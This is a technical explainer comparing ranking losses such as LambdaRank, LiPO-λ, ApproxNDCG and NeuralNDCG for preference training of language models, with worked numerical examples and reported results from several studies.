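A smooth version of the metric seemed hard to build because the sort involves every document at once. But gradient descent needs only an objective's gradient, not its value. Once the documents are sorted by score, it is fairly easy to say which ones should move up and how strongly, even without a function that has those gradients. Burges and colleagues called the push on a document λ and compared it to a force on a point mass. The two documents in a pair get equal and opposite pushes, as in Newton's third law, so the average score doesn't drift.

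They found the size of the push by trial and error. They wrote ten candidate rules, including one that joined documents by springs and one that estimated the slope of NDCG from finite differences. They then kept the rule that worked best on web-search validation data. For a pair in which i has the higher label, it is

λ_ij = σ(s_j − s_i) · |ΔNDCG_ij|

The first factor is the ordinary pairwise gradient, the same as DPO's. The second is how much NDCG would change if i and j swapped ranks and all other items kept theirs.

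On artificial data, LambdaRank clearly beat RankNet. On web-search data, a linear model trained with LambdaRank did about as well as a two-layer network trained with RankNet when NDCG covered more of the top ten results. On a company's internal search data, with only 400 queries, LambdaRank's lead over RankNet was within the margin of error. Rankers still use LambdaRank's weighting rule, which people adopted because it worked. The *Learning to Rank* documentation for XGBoost, a popular decision-tree library, describes the scaling as done "in the hope of including ranking information".

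A set of pushes may not be the gradient of any function. It can be one only if the effect of s_k on the push on j equals the effect of s_j on the push on k. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, points out that for any fixed order of the documents, such a function is easy to write down as the pairwise loss times the change in NDCG. The difficulty is that the weights change when the order does.

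### The LiPO-λ loss

Liu and colleagues write the loss for a response list as

L = Σ_{ψ_i > ψ_j} w_ij · log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

w_ij = |g_i − g_j| · |d(r_i) − d(r_j)|

The lambda weight follows from the definition of DCG. Responses i and j together contribute g_i d(r_i) + g_j d(r_j) before they swap ranks and g_i d(r_j) + g_j d(r_i) afterward. The weight is the absolute difference between these sums, |(g_i − g_j)(d(r_i) − d(r_j))|.

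The ranks come from the current model's scores, so the weights change during training. ListMLE, by contrast, uses only the fixed order of the labels. When computing the gradient, the software treats each weight as a constant, which is exact as long as the model's ranking stays the same.

The discount factor concentrates the weight at the top of the list. The discounts of ranks 1 and 2 differ by 0.369 and those of ranks 7 and 8 by 0.018, so the order of the last two responses in a list of eight hardly matters. The worst response can still be pushed down strongly by its pairs with the responses at the top.

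With only two responses per prompt, the discount difference is always 0.369, so the weight depends only on the labels. In this case, LiPO-λ is DPO with more weight on pairs that have a clear winner.

Burges and colleagues divide each weight by the ideal DCG. Liu and colleagues don't, so their weights measure changes in DCG rather than NDCG, and lists with larger gains count for more. The effect is moderate when labels lie between 0 and 1. For example, the ideal DCG is 1.25 for a list with labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and 0.89 for one with labels 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.

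The weighting adds little computation. Burges and colleagues add up all the pushes on each document and then run one backward pass per document, instead of passing every pair through the network. Eight responses form 28 pairs but need only eight backward passes. The weight also doesn't depend on which pairwise loss it multiplies. For example, Rax, the library that Liu and colleagues used, accepts a lambda-weight function as an option for its pairwise hinge loss.

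### How much goes to pairs already in order

In the running example, the model's ranking is B, A, C, D, so only A and B are in the wrong order. Multiplying each pair's weight by the logistic factor σ(s_j − s_i) gives how strongly that pair pushes on its two scores.

| Pair | Lead of the better response | Weight | Logistic factor | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.3 | 0.096 | 0.574 | 0.055 |
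| A, C | 0.1 | 0.089 | 0.475 | 0.042 |
| A, D | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.378 | 0.076 |
| B, C | 0.4 | 0.211 | 0.401 | 0.085 |
| B, D | 0.8 | 0.422 | 0.310 | 0.131 |
| C, D | 0.4 | 0.022 | 0.401 | 0.009 |

The pair B and D is correctly ordered by the widest margin, yet its push is more than twice that of A and B. The five correctly ordered pairs get 86% of the total push, compared with 77% without the lambda weights, so the weights here shift push away from the only misordered pair.

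The reason is the absolute value in the weight. Swapping A and B would raise DCG by 0.096, and swapping B and D would lower it by 0.422. The weight depends only on the size of the change, so training works to keep correctly ordered pairs in order as well as to fix misordered ones. Only the logistic factor depends on whether a pair is in the right order, and it is near one half for every pair when the scores are close together. Early in training, each pair's share of the gradient therefore depends mostly on its weight.

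If A and B stay 0.3 apart, the push on B and D falls below the push on A and B once B leads D by more than 1.90. A larger error between A and B would not be enough, because their logistic factor can't exceed 1, which limits their push to 0.096 at these ranks.

The balance is very different when the mistake lowers NDCG a lot. If B and D exchanged scores, the worst response would be in first place, and the misordered pairs would get 91% of the total push. The loss therefore corrects a bad response at the top faster than it corrects the order of two good ones.

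The pushes on each response add up to +0.173 for A, +0.161 for B, −0.118 for C and −0.215 for D. A gains on B at a rate of only 0.012, because B's pairs with C and D push B up almost as fast as A rises. An unweighted loss with the same total push would close the gap about 16 times faster. If the scores could move freely, A would still overtake B eventually, since the pushes from pairs with C and D fade as those responses fall behind.

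Whether this is a fault depends on what the list is for. The labels of A and B are close, and NDCG is already 0.941. Keeping both well above D guards against a much larger drop in NDCG, and most of the rules that Burges and colleagues tried were designed to keep pushing correctly ordered pairs apart until they had a safe margin. But someone who wants the model to produce the best answer, rather than one of the good ones, may prefer the unweighted loss at this point.

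### Jumps, ties and small label gaps

The weights change abruptly whenever two scores cross. Suppose A's score has risen to 0.5, equal to B's, while the scores of C and D are unchanged. As A passes B, the weight on the pair A and D rises from 0.200 to 0.569, and the weight on the pair B and D falls from 0.422 to 0.148. The total push on A rises from 0.146 to 0.361, and the total push on B falls from 0.168 to 0.020.

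Just before the crossing, then, B's upward push is stronger than A's, so B would pull ahead again. The first-place response has the largest discount differences with the rest, so its pairs with worse responses push it up hardest, even if it should rank lower. A can overtake B only after C and D have fallen further behind.

The loss also jumps at the crossing, rising from 0.462 to 0.547 even though NDCG reaches 1 at that moment. The weights increase because the top position is worth more with A in it. Since the loss can rise while the ranking improves, NDCG is a safer measure of progress. Burges and colleagues used it this way, lowering the learning rate according to NDCG on the top ten documents. In practice, each update averages over many lists, which makes the jumps less abrupt than in a single list.

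While every score is still zero, the weights depend on how the program breaks ties. If it keeps the responses in their stored order, the push on B is +0.054 when the best response comes first and +0.204 when the worst comes first. Shuffling tied responses avoids this dependence. Averaged over all orders, the discount difference of any pair in a list of four is 0.306, so the first step weights pairs only by the difference in their gains. Training can leave the starting point under any of these rules, because the logistic factor of a tied pair is one half. As Burges notes, the loss still pushes apart items with different labels and equal scores.

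Responses with equal labels don't form a pair in the sum, so LiPO-λ avoids the arbitrary order that ListMLE imposes on them. Pairs with close labels get tiny weights. In a list of three, the pair at ranks 1 and 3 has a weight of 0.490 if its labels are 0.99 and 0.01, but 0.0098 if they are 0.51 and 0.49. Like NDCG, LiPO-λ is insensitive to small gaps, and lists with wide gaps dominate each update. If a grader gave most answers nearly the same mark, LiPO-λ would have few lists to learn from.

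### Which part of the weight matters

Liu and colleagues tested whether both factors in the weight help by replacing one or both with a constant. The running example shows how differently the four versions distribute the gradient.

| Version | Weight on A, B | Weight on B, D | Share of total push on A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 0.096 | 0.422 | 14% |
| Constant gain difference | 0.369 | 0.569 | 28% |
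| Constant discount difference | 0.259 | 0.741 | 11% |
| Constant weight | 1 | 1 | 23% |

If the gain difference is constant, each pair's weight depends on the two responses' ranks but not on how far apart their labels are. If the discount difference is constant instead, the weight depends only on the labels, so it doesn't jump when the ranks change. If the whole weight is constant, the loss is DPO applied to all pairs.

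They trained T5-large (770 million parameters) on lists of eight responses from Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of forum-post summaries, and AnthropicHH, a dataset of dialogues with an assistant. The full weight worked best on both datasets, but it beat the constant one by only 2.1 percentage points on summaries and 1.5 on dialogues, according to the reward model that had also graded the training lists. The result supports using both factors together. It doesn't establish that the logarithmic discount is the right one, because Liu and colleagues took the gain and discount from earlier search work and compared them only with constants.

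They also varied the length of the lists on Reddit TL;DR. Most losses improved when the lists grew beyond two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as they grew longer. A plausible explanation is that longer lists contain more pairs of responses that are similar in quality. A constant weight gives these pairs as much influence as pairs with a clear difference, whereas the lambda weight gives them less. In this design, the number of comparisons the reward model makes to label a list grows with the square of its length. Liu and colleagues suggest that future work use only some of these comparisons.

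### Trees of reasoning steps

*TPO* (Liao, Chu and Wang, 2024) applies the lambda weight to mathematical reasoning. A model can explore a problem as a tree by writing several possible next steps from the same point. The paths through the tree are responses that share their opening steps and then diverge to right or wrong answers. DPO trains on pairs, so earlier work picked one good and one bad path and discarded the rest. TPO grades all the paths and trains on the whole list.

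Liao and colleagues began with 10,795 problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. They had Qwen2-7B-Instruct continue the correct solution from intermediate steps to produce eight more solutions per problem. ChatGPT then graded all ten from −100 to 100, using the correct solution as a reference.

TPO's loss is LiPO-λ with one change. A response's score is the sum of its steps' scores, so the difference between two responses' scores is the sum of the differences between matching steps. Steps that both responses share cancel out. TPO multiplies each remaining difference by 1 plus the cosine similarity of the two steps' embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning), so differences between similar steps get up to twice the weight of differences between unrelated ones. This seems to conflict with TPO's stated aim of concentrating on the steps that distinguish responses.

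Liao and colleagues compared several ranking losses on four mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Loss | Qwen2-7B | DeepSeekMath-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on one pair per problem | 50.89 | 71.92 |
| Single softmax | 49.07 | 70.43 |
| ListMLE | 51.62 | 71.87 |
| Pairwise logistic | 53.27 | 72.65 |
| TPO with lambda weight | 54.43 | 73.36 |

The weighted loss scored highest with both models, but the weight may not explain all of its lead over the pairwise loss. The pairwise figures almost exactly match those that Liao and colleagues report for a version of DPO that pairs only the best response with each of the others. If these are the same runs, the pairwise loss used nine pairs per list, against up to 45 for TPO, and lacked the step adjustment. Removing that adjustment lowers TPO to 54.00 and 73.11. Its remaining lead of about 0.7 points with Qwen and 0.5 with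 DeepSeekMath would then come from both the weight and the extra pairs. With Qwen, going from one pair to several brought a larger gain of 2.4 points.

Accuracy rose steadily with list length, as it did in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. Another result fits the lambda weight less well. When Liao and colleagues trained models with DPO on rejected answers of varying quality, the models did best with answers of middling quality. They thought very poor answers differed too much from the correct one for the model to learn much from them, and nearly correct answers differed too little. The lambda weight also gives small differences less weight, but it keeps increasing with the label gap, so very poor answers have more influence than middling ones at the same rank.

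Training on mathematics also lowered Qwen2-7B's score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 75.0% to 65.9% with TPO and to 68.3% with DPO. Liao and colleagues suspect that the model forgot some of what it had learned about code, and they list stronger forgetting among TPO's limitations.

### Alignment as training a retriever

Jin and colleagues based their training method, LarPO, on a comparison between a language model and a search engine's retriever. LarPO creates new lists in each round, whereas Liu and colleagues use fixed ones. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and training on the ranked lists produces the model for the next round.

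One of LarPO's three losses carries the name LambdaRank, but it has no lambda weight. Its formula is

L = −Σ_{i<j} log σ(s_i − s_j)

with the responses in order of reward. This is the pairwise logistic loss over all pairs, the same as the constant-weight version that Liu and colleagues found inferior to LiPO-λ. Its results are therefore evidence about using many pairs, and they say nothing about weighting them by NDCG.

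The other two losses are ListMLE and a contrastive loss that compares the best response with several worse ones in a single softmax. Jin and colleagues tested all three on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted so that longer answers have no advantage. FsfairX and LLM-Blender are the reward models.

| Model | Reward model | Responses per prompt | All pairs ("LambdaRank") | ListMLE | Contrastive |
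|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | FsfairX | 4 | 43.8 | 49.8 | 43.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | FsfairX | 4 | 40.3 | 38.0 | 38.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | FsfairX | 10 | 41.9 | 39.6 | 43.0 |
| Mistral 7B base | LLM-Blender | 10 | 34.9 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| Mistral 7B base | FsfairX | 10 | 35.8 | 36.6 | 41.5 |

Each loss scores highest in at least one comparison. With Mistral 7B base, changing only the reward model moves the all-pairs loss from first place to last. Jin and colleagues conclude that losses over whole lists generally beat the ordinary pairwise loss, which scored 41.4 with Gemma and 36.4 with Mistral in the four-response experiments. But the pairwise runs generated only two responses per prompt, so the other runs also had better responses to choose from. The all-pairs and ListMLE runs used only the two best and two worst responses, which left out the middle six when the model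 generated ten.

Jin and colleagues also studied which bad responses are most useful when training with DPO on school mathematics problems. The model improved most when the rejected answer was a wrong solution it was likely to write itself, and least when the rejected answer was unrelated text. Search engineers call such plausible mistakes hard negatives. A real lambda weight would favour them without any special selection, because a response with a low label and a high score is near the top of the model's ranking, where swapping it with a better response lower down changes NDCG the most.

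## Smoothing the ranks: ApproxNDCG

LambdaRank defines a rule for the gradient without specifying which function, if any, it is the gradient of. ApproxNDCG takes the more usual route of replacing NDCG with a smooth function of the scores and differentiating that. Burges and colleagues saw sorting as the obstacle. *A general approximation framework for direct optimization of information retrieval measures* (Qin, Liu and Li, 2009) avoids sorting because NDCG needs only each item's rank, which can be found by counting the items with higher scores.

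### Soft ranks

The exact rank of response j is one plus a count, to which every other response adds 1 if it is ahead of j and 0 if it is behind. Qin and colleagues replace this yes-or-no comparison with a logistic function of the score difference:

r̂_j = 1 + Σ_{i≠j} σ(α(s_i − s_j))

A response far ahead of j still adds almost 1 and one far behind adds almost 0, but a tied response adds one half. The steepness α sets how wide a lead has to be before it counts in full. Putting the soft rank into the discount gives the approximate metric, and the loss is its negative:

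ApproxNDCG = (1/ideal DCG) · Σ_j g_j · d(r̂_j)

In the running example, the soft ranks are as follows.

| Response | Exact rank | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.43 | 2.27 | 2.08 |
| B | 1 | 2.14 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| C | 3 | 2.52 | 2.62 | 2.92 |
| D | 4 | 2.91 | 3.79 | 4.00 |
| **NDCG** | 0.941 | 0.730 | 0.840 | 0.934 |

The soft ranks in each column add up to 10, like the exact ranks, because the two terms for each pair of responses add up to 1. At α = 1 the soft ranks cluster around 2.5, so no response gets the full weight of first place, which makes the approximate NDCG so low. At α = 25 only A and C, whose scores differ by 0.1, have soft ranks visibly different from their exact ranks.

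Qin and colleagues approximate NDCG@k by adding a second logistic function that shrinks each response's contribution toward zero as its soft rank passes k + ½. The lists of responses in language-model alignment are short enough to use in full, so the simpler version without this cutoff usually suffices.

### The gradient

The chain rule gives the gradient in three factors. If response j gains on response i, the change in j's own term of the metric is, apart from the constant ideal DCG,

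g_j · |d′(r̂_j)| · α σ(1 − σ)

where σ is short for σ(α(s_i − s_j)).

The gain g_j gives good responses more weight. D has a gain of zero, so its own rank adds nothing to the metric, and training changes its score only because that score affects the ranks of the other responses.

The slope of the discount, |d′(r)| = ln 2 / ((1 + r) · ln²(1 + r)), measures how much a small improvement in rank is worth. It falls from 0.721 at rank 1 to 0.191, 0.090 and 0.054 at ranks 2, 3 and 4, so improvements near the top count most.

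The factor α σ(1 − σ) is the rate at which the comparison changes with the difference between the two scores. It peaks at α/4 when the scores are tied and falls toward zero as they move apart. A higher α makes the peak taller and narrower.

When j gains on i, i's soft rank also gets worse by exactly as much as j's improves. Writing v_j for g_j · |d′(r̂_j)|, the pair's total push on j is

(α/ideal DCG) · σ(1 − σ) · (v_j − v_i)

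and the push on i is equal and opposite. LambdaRank's pairs also push with equal and opposite force, but there the labels decide the direction. Here the response with the larger v goes up, and that need not be the better one.

| α | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C | Push on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.035 | +0.028 | −0.021 | −0.042 |
| 5 | +0.041 | +0.180 | −0.159 | −0.061 |
| 25 | +0.157 | +0.003 | −0.160 | 0.000 |

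At α = 5, B rises more than four times as fast as A, which worsens the list's only mistake, the misordered pair A and B. At α = 25, 98% of the gradient comes from A and C, which are already in the right order and happen to have close scores. The other 2% comes from A and B, and it pushes A down.

### A dip between two orders

The wrong-way push comes from the shape of the discount, which is steep near rank 1, where B is, and much flatter near rank 2, where A is. As A approaches B from below, both move towards rank 1.5, and B's discount falls more than A's rises. At a tie, each has a discount of 0.756, which is lower than 0.815, the average of the discounts at ranks 1 and 2.

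ApproxNDCG therefore has a dip where the true metric has a step up. Suppose α is 25 and A's score rises from 0.2 while the other three scores stay fixed. The approximate NDCG rises from 0.934 to a small peak of 0.939 when A reaches about 0.28. It then falls to 0.904 just before A reaches B's score of 0.5, and climbs towards 1 after that. Gradient ascent would stop at the small peak. The pair pushes A upwards only when A's score is within about 0.02 of B's.

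Qin and colleagues warn that NDCG and its approximations have many local optima. They therefore train from several random starting points and keep the best result, and they found that a steeper approximation needs more restarts. On OHSUMED, a medical search dataset with 106 queries, a linear model trained this way reached an NDCG@1 of 0.577, compared with 0.533 for the best of four other methods. The gap was smaller for NDCG over whole lists, at 0.668 compared with 0.664.

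Random restarts aren't an option for a language model, since they would throw away everything it learned in pre-training. Qin and colleagues also suggest starting from a model trained with a more robust ranking method, which is easier to apply to a language model. One could train with a pairwise loss first and switch to ApproxNDCG once most pairs are in order.

Preference training usually starts with every score at zero, which is a fairly good starting point. All the soft ranks are then 2.5, and the push on each response is proportional to its gain minus the list's average gain. At α = 25, the pushes on A to D are +0.940, +0.438, −0.379 and −0.999, all in the right direction without a tie-breaking rule. The dip becomes a problem only if noise or updates from other prompts put a worse response clearly ahead.

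### Only the product of α and β matters

With the usual language-model score, the difference s_i − s_j is β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, where a log-ratio is the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. Each comparison multiplies this difference in log-ratios by α·β, and the loss depends on α and β only through that product. Halving β and doubling α therefore gives the same loss and the same gradient for the model's parameters. Zhao and colleagues point out that the product controls the accuracy of the approximation. When they vary β from 0.01 to 1 with α fixed at 25, they also vary the product from 0.25 to 25.

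Their main setting is α = 25 and β = 0.1, so αβ = 2.5. The table shows the effect of this setting on a pair of responses.

| Difference in log-ratio | Change in relative probability | Value of the comparison | Slope, as share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.500 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 0.777 | 69% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.924 | 28% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 0.993 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 times | 0.999 | 0.2% |

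A log-ratio difference of one thus already counts as 92% of a full rank, and a difference of two leaves almost no gradient. A difference of two is small for long texts. If two responses have 200 tokens each, training produces this difference by making one response's tokens about 1% more probable, on average, relative to the other's.

The gradient fades in the same way for pairs in the wrong order. When the log-ratio difference is three in the wrong direction, as it is for A and B at β = 0.1, DPO's gradient is larger than at a tie, while ApproxNDCG's is almost zero. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, gives vanishing gradients and accumulated errors in the soft ranks as two possible reasons for ApproxNDCG's weak results. The running example favours the gradient explanation, since at α = 25 the accumulated error lowers NDCG by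 only 0.007.

### Which way α works

An appendix to the study by Zhao and colleagues contradicts this account of α, reporting that the accuracy of ApproxNDCG "decreases as α increases, which is opposite to NeuralNDCG". Another appendix associates low α with spiky gradients and high α with smooth ones.

The formula implies the reverse, because a higher α makes the logistic function steeper and so closer to the yes-or-no comparison it replaces. Qin and colleagues prove that the possible error in the soft ranks shrinks as α grows if no scores are tied. In their experiments, the measured error in NDCG also shrank.

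The same happens with the list that Zhao and colleagues use for their plots, which has five responses with labels from 1 down to 0.2. The last four have scores equal to their labels. If the first response's score also equals its label, the order is perfect and the true NDCG is 1, but the formula gives 0.873 at α = 5 and 0.998 at α = 25.

The sentence in the appendix is also inconsistent. NeuralNDCG, which smooths the sort instead of the ranks, becomes less accurate as its temperature τ rises, so ApproxNDCG can be its opposite only if it becomes more accurate as α rises. The most likely explanation is a wording error, which was already in the 2024 version. High α gives an accurate approximation with narrow spikes in the gradient, and low α gives a loose, smooth one. Raising α to calm unstable training, as the appendix implies one should, would probably make the instability worse.

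Greater steepness doesn't improve the approximation for tied responses, however, because two tied responses share their ranks equally at any α. At the start of training, the approximate NDCG of the running example is 0.701 for any α, although random orders average 0.811.

### Adding noise to the scores

ApproxNDCG attracted new interest once search rankers became neural networks. *A Stochastic Treatment of Learning to Rank Scoring Functions* (Bruch, Han and colleagues, 2020) tries to fix a weakness that ApproxNDCG shares with other close approximations of ranking metrics. When two documents are in the right order, the loss does little or nothing to push their scores further apart. If the gap is small, a minor change to the query or either document could then reverse the order.

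To fix this, they add Gumbel noise to every score during training, compute the loss on the noisy scores, and average over several draws. Sorting by the noisy scores produces random orders that follow the Plackett–Luce model. If a pair is correctly ordered by only a narrow lead, the noise often reverses it, and the resulting loss pushes the scores apart. With a noise scale of 1, a lead of 0.1 reverses in 48% of draws, a lead of 1 in 27%, and a lead of 3 in 5%.

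The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution centred on zero, so the method amounts to adding logistic noise inside each comparison. Bruch and colleagues liken this to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to make it generalise better.

Noise should also reduce the dip between two orders. If α is high compared with the noise, most draws put A clearly above or below B, and few give both rank 1.5. The average over draws then rises steadily with A's score, because the better order becomes more frequent.

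Bruch and colleagues tested the method on web-search data with eight draws per list. They set α to 10 for ApproxNDCG, and the noise scale to 1 for neural networks and 0.25 for decision trees. The table gives NDCG@5 in percent. LambdaMART applies LambdaRank's gradient to decision trees.

| Method | Web30K, plain | Web30K, with noise | Yahoo, plain | Yahoo, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApproxNDCG | 45.38 | 47.48 | 72.32 | 72.69 |
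| LambdaMART | 49.39 | 49.44 | 74.97 | 75.16 |
| Single softmax | 43.06 | 43.28 | – | – |

ApproxNDCG gained the most from the noise. The single-softmax loss, which already penalises scores that are too close together, did not gain significantly, as Bruch and colleagues had predicted. The noisy version of ApproxNDCG used a smaller network with dropout and a different optimiser, so noise may not explain all of its improvement. But it also learned faster and reached a higher NDCG when noise was the only change. It still scored lower than LambdaMART trained without noise.

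TensorFlow's ranking library includes the noisy version of ApproxNDCG and uses the same settings by default, expressing α = 10 as a temperature of 0.1. These defaults would suit a language model poorly because β shrinks its scores. At β = 0.1, a response that leads by three in log-ratio leads by only 0.3 in score, and noise with a scale of 1 would reverse the pair in 43% of draws. Training would have to widen the log-ratio difference to about 29 to reduce reversals to 5%. If the noise scale were also reduced to 0.1, in line with β, a difference of about three would achieve the same 5%.

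## Smoothing the sort: NeuralNDCG and sorting networks

The dip in ApproxNDCG comes from applying a curved discount to fractional ranks. A loss can avoid the dip by keeping the ranks as whole numbers and letting several responses share each one. Rank 1 then always has a discount of 1, and its gain is a mixture, such as 60% of B's gain and 40% of A's. Such a loss requires a soft version of the sort itself.

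### Sorting as a matrix

A ranking can be written as a permutation matrix P, with one row per rank and one column per response. An entry is 1 if the response holds that rank and 0 otherwise. The middle part of this table shows P for the running example, in which the model ranks the responses B, A, C, D.

| | A | B | C | D | Gain at this rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.741 |
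| Rank 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rank 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.320 |
| Rank 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying P by the list of gains puts the gains in ranked order, as in the last column. DCG is the sum of these sorted gains times the discounts:

DCG = Σ_i d(i) · Σ_j P_ij g_j

The gains and discounts in this formula are constants. Only P depends on the scores, and its entries jump between 0 and 1 when two scores cross. Replacing P with a soft permutation matrix, in which P_ij is the share of rank i assigned to response j, makes the expression smooth. Each rank's fixed discount is then applied to a weighted average of the responses' gains, whereas ApproxNDCG keeps each response's gain fixed and smooths its discount.

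### NeuralSort

Grover and colleagues introduced NeuralSort, a formula for such a matrix, in 2019. Row i is a softmax over the responses:

P̂_ij = softmax over j of [ (K + 1 − 2i) · s_j − Σ_m |s_j − s_m| ] / τ

The first term favours high scores in the top rows and low scores in the bottom rows, because its coefficient falls from K − 1 in row 1 to −(K − 1) in row K. The second term penalises scores that lie far from the others. Together they make the expression in brackets largest for the response whose true rank is i. To see why, take two responses next to each other in the model's ranking, at ranks r and r + 1, with a score gap of δ. In row i, their bracketed values differ by

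δ · (1 + 2(r − i))

This is positive when r is at least i and negative when r is smaller. The values therefore rise up to rank i and fall after it, so as τ approaches zero, the softmax puts all of the row's weight on the response at rank i.

In the running example at τ = 1, the matrix is still far from a clean sort.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 0.313 | 0.423 | 0.232 | 0.031 |
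| Rank 2 | 0.343 | 0.254 | 0.310 | 0.093 |
| Rank 3 | 0.307 | 0.125 | 0.340 | 0.228 |
| Rank 4 | 0.218 | 0.049 | 0.294 | 0.439 |
| Column total | 1.182 | 0.851 | 1.176 | 0.792 |

The largest entry in each row belongs to the right response, but B holds only 42% of first place.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the effect of temperature with the scores 9, 1, 5 and 2. The soft sort should turn these into 9, 5, 2 and 1.

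| τ | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.1 | 9.000 | 5.000 | 2.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8.928 | 4.942 | 1.860 | 1.264 |
| 10 | 6.686 | 4.845 | 3.213 | 2.256 |

The table's caption mentions only NeuralSort, but the values fit a matrix that has also gone through the column correction described below. The softmax formula alone gives 6.20, 4.41, 3.00 and 2.19 at τ = 10.

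A temperature of 1 gives an almost exact sort in this example because the scores are several units apart. In preference training with β = 0.1, the scores more often differ by tenths. Multiplying every score by a constant multiplies both terms in the formula by it, so the matrix depends on β and τ only through β/τ. Zhao and colleagues use β = 0.1 and τ = 1, which blurs log-ratios of 9, 1, 5 and 2 exactly as much as the temperature in the last row of the table blurs the scores.

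### When a response counts more than once

The softmax makes every row sum to one, but nothing makes the columns sum to one. In the running example, A's shares of the four ranks total 1.18 and D's only 0.79. This is because the penalty on outlying scores lowers D's entries in every row, while A and C, with scores near the middle, remain candidates for every rank. The sorted gains therefore sum to 2.188, although the four responses' original gains sum to only 2.061.

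Sinkhorn scaling corrects this. It divides each column by its total, which changes the row totals, then divides each row by its total, which changes the column totals slightly, and repeats until all the totals are close to one. In the running example, three or four rounds bring every total within 0.001 of one. B's share of first place rises to 0.495 and A's falls to 0.266. Zhao and colleagues run 50 rounds on each list's 8-by-8 matrix. Sharper matrices need more rounds because most of their entries are close to zero and corrections spread slowly through the matrix.

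The correction matters more than these totals suggest. At the start of training, all four scores are tied. The table shows what happens at τ = 1 when the score of one response then rises by 0.1. For the true NDCG, the other three responses are in random order.

| Change from the tie | True NDCG, on average | Soft NDCG with scaling | Soft NDCG without scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
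| Best response (A) rises | 0.954 | 0.825 | 0.790 |
| Worst response (D) rises | 0.659 | 0.796 | 0.834 |

Without scaling, the soft metric falls when the best response, A, moves ahead and rises when the worst, D, does. Moving a response away from the others shrinks its column total, so the metric counts A's gain less than once when A moves ahead. When D moves away, the other three responses take up more of the matrix and their gains count more than once. Spreading all four scores in the right order still improves the unscaled metric, so a model can learn something from it, but many single steps in the right direction lower it.

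Scaling also removes the outlier penalty. The penalty multiplies every entry in a column by the same factor, and dividing the column by its total cancels that factor. Complete scaling therefore gives the same matrix as starting from exp((K + 1 − 2i) · s_j/τ) alone. The result is therefore smooth even at ties, where the absolute differences in NeuralSort have a kink.

### NeuralNDCG and the PPA loss

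Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski (2021), in *NeuralNDCG*, put NeuralSort into the NDCG formula to train search rankers. They report that the resulting loss beat earlier attempts to optimise NDCG directly and was competitive with the best methods of other kinds. *UniUD Submission to the EPIC-Kitchens-100 Multi-Instance Retrieval Challenge 2023* (2023) applies NeuralNDCG to a retrieval contest, with labels from a relevance function.

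Zhao and colleagues brought it to language models. Their method, Permutative Preference Alignment (PPA), uses the usual score and minimises the negative of

NeuralNDCG = (1/ideal DCG) · Σ_i d(i) · [scale(P̂) · g]_i

where scale(P̂) is the NeuralSort matrix after Sinkhorn scaling and g is the list of gains. The value for the running example at τ = 1 is 0.884, compared with a true NDCG of 0.941.

By Birkhoff's theorem, a matrix whose rows and columns all add up to one is always a weighted average of permutation matrices. Since the formula is linear in the matrix, NeuralNDCG with complete scaling is a weighted average of the true NDCG of different orders, so it can't exceed 1 or fall below the score of the worst order. When all scores are tied, it equals the average over random orders, 0.811, whereas ApproxNDCG gives 0.701. When the top two responses are tied and score well above the rest, NeuralNDCG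 equals the average for the two possible orders, so it doesn't have the dip between them that traps ApproxNDCG.

The gradient reflects this in the running example, where the pushes on A, B, C and D at τ = 1 are about +0.10, +0.02, −0.07 and −0.06. A rises more than four times as fast as B, which helps fix the one misordered pair. ApproxNDCG at α = 5 instead raises B more than four times as fast as A. At the tied start, though, the two methods push in exactly the same direction.

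With two responses, the matrix needs no scaling, and the better response's share of first place is σ((s_1 − s_2)/τ). NeuralNDCG is then the worse order's NDCG plus this share times the difference in NDCG between the two orders. Like the Mallows loss, and unlike DPO, NeuralNDCG takes no logarithm of the logistic function, so its gradient approaches zero when the two scores are far apart, whichever response scores higher.

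With two responses, τ = 1 in NeuralNDCG corresponds to α = 1 in ApproxNDCG. Zhao and colleagues use τ = 1 and α = 25, so for a pair their ApproxNDCG is 25 times as steep as their NeuralNDCG. Although they chose both settings by tuning, the difference between their results for the two losses combines the effect of smoothing the sort with the effect of much heavier smoothing. The gap in steepness narrows on longer lists because the coefficients in the NeuralSort formula grow with K.

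### What the parts of PPA contribute

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B on lists of eight, removing or replacing one part of the loss at a time. The table shows each version's win rate (%) against the fine-tuned model from which training started, as judged by two reward models. The second, ArmoRM, had also labelled the training data.

| Version | Pair-preference model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
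| PPA | 64.25 | 61.36 |
| No Sinkhorn scaling | 57.32 | 56.20 |
| Label ψ as the gain | 63.49 | 61.28 |
| NDCG@4 | 61.92 | 59.35 |
| Discount 1/r | 62.78 | 59.76 |
| Discount 1/√r | 63.16 | 60.19 |
| Discount 1/r² | 62.47 | 60.19 |

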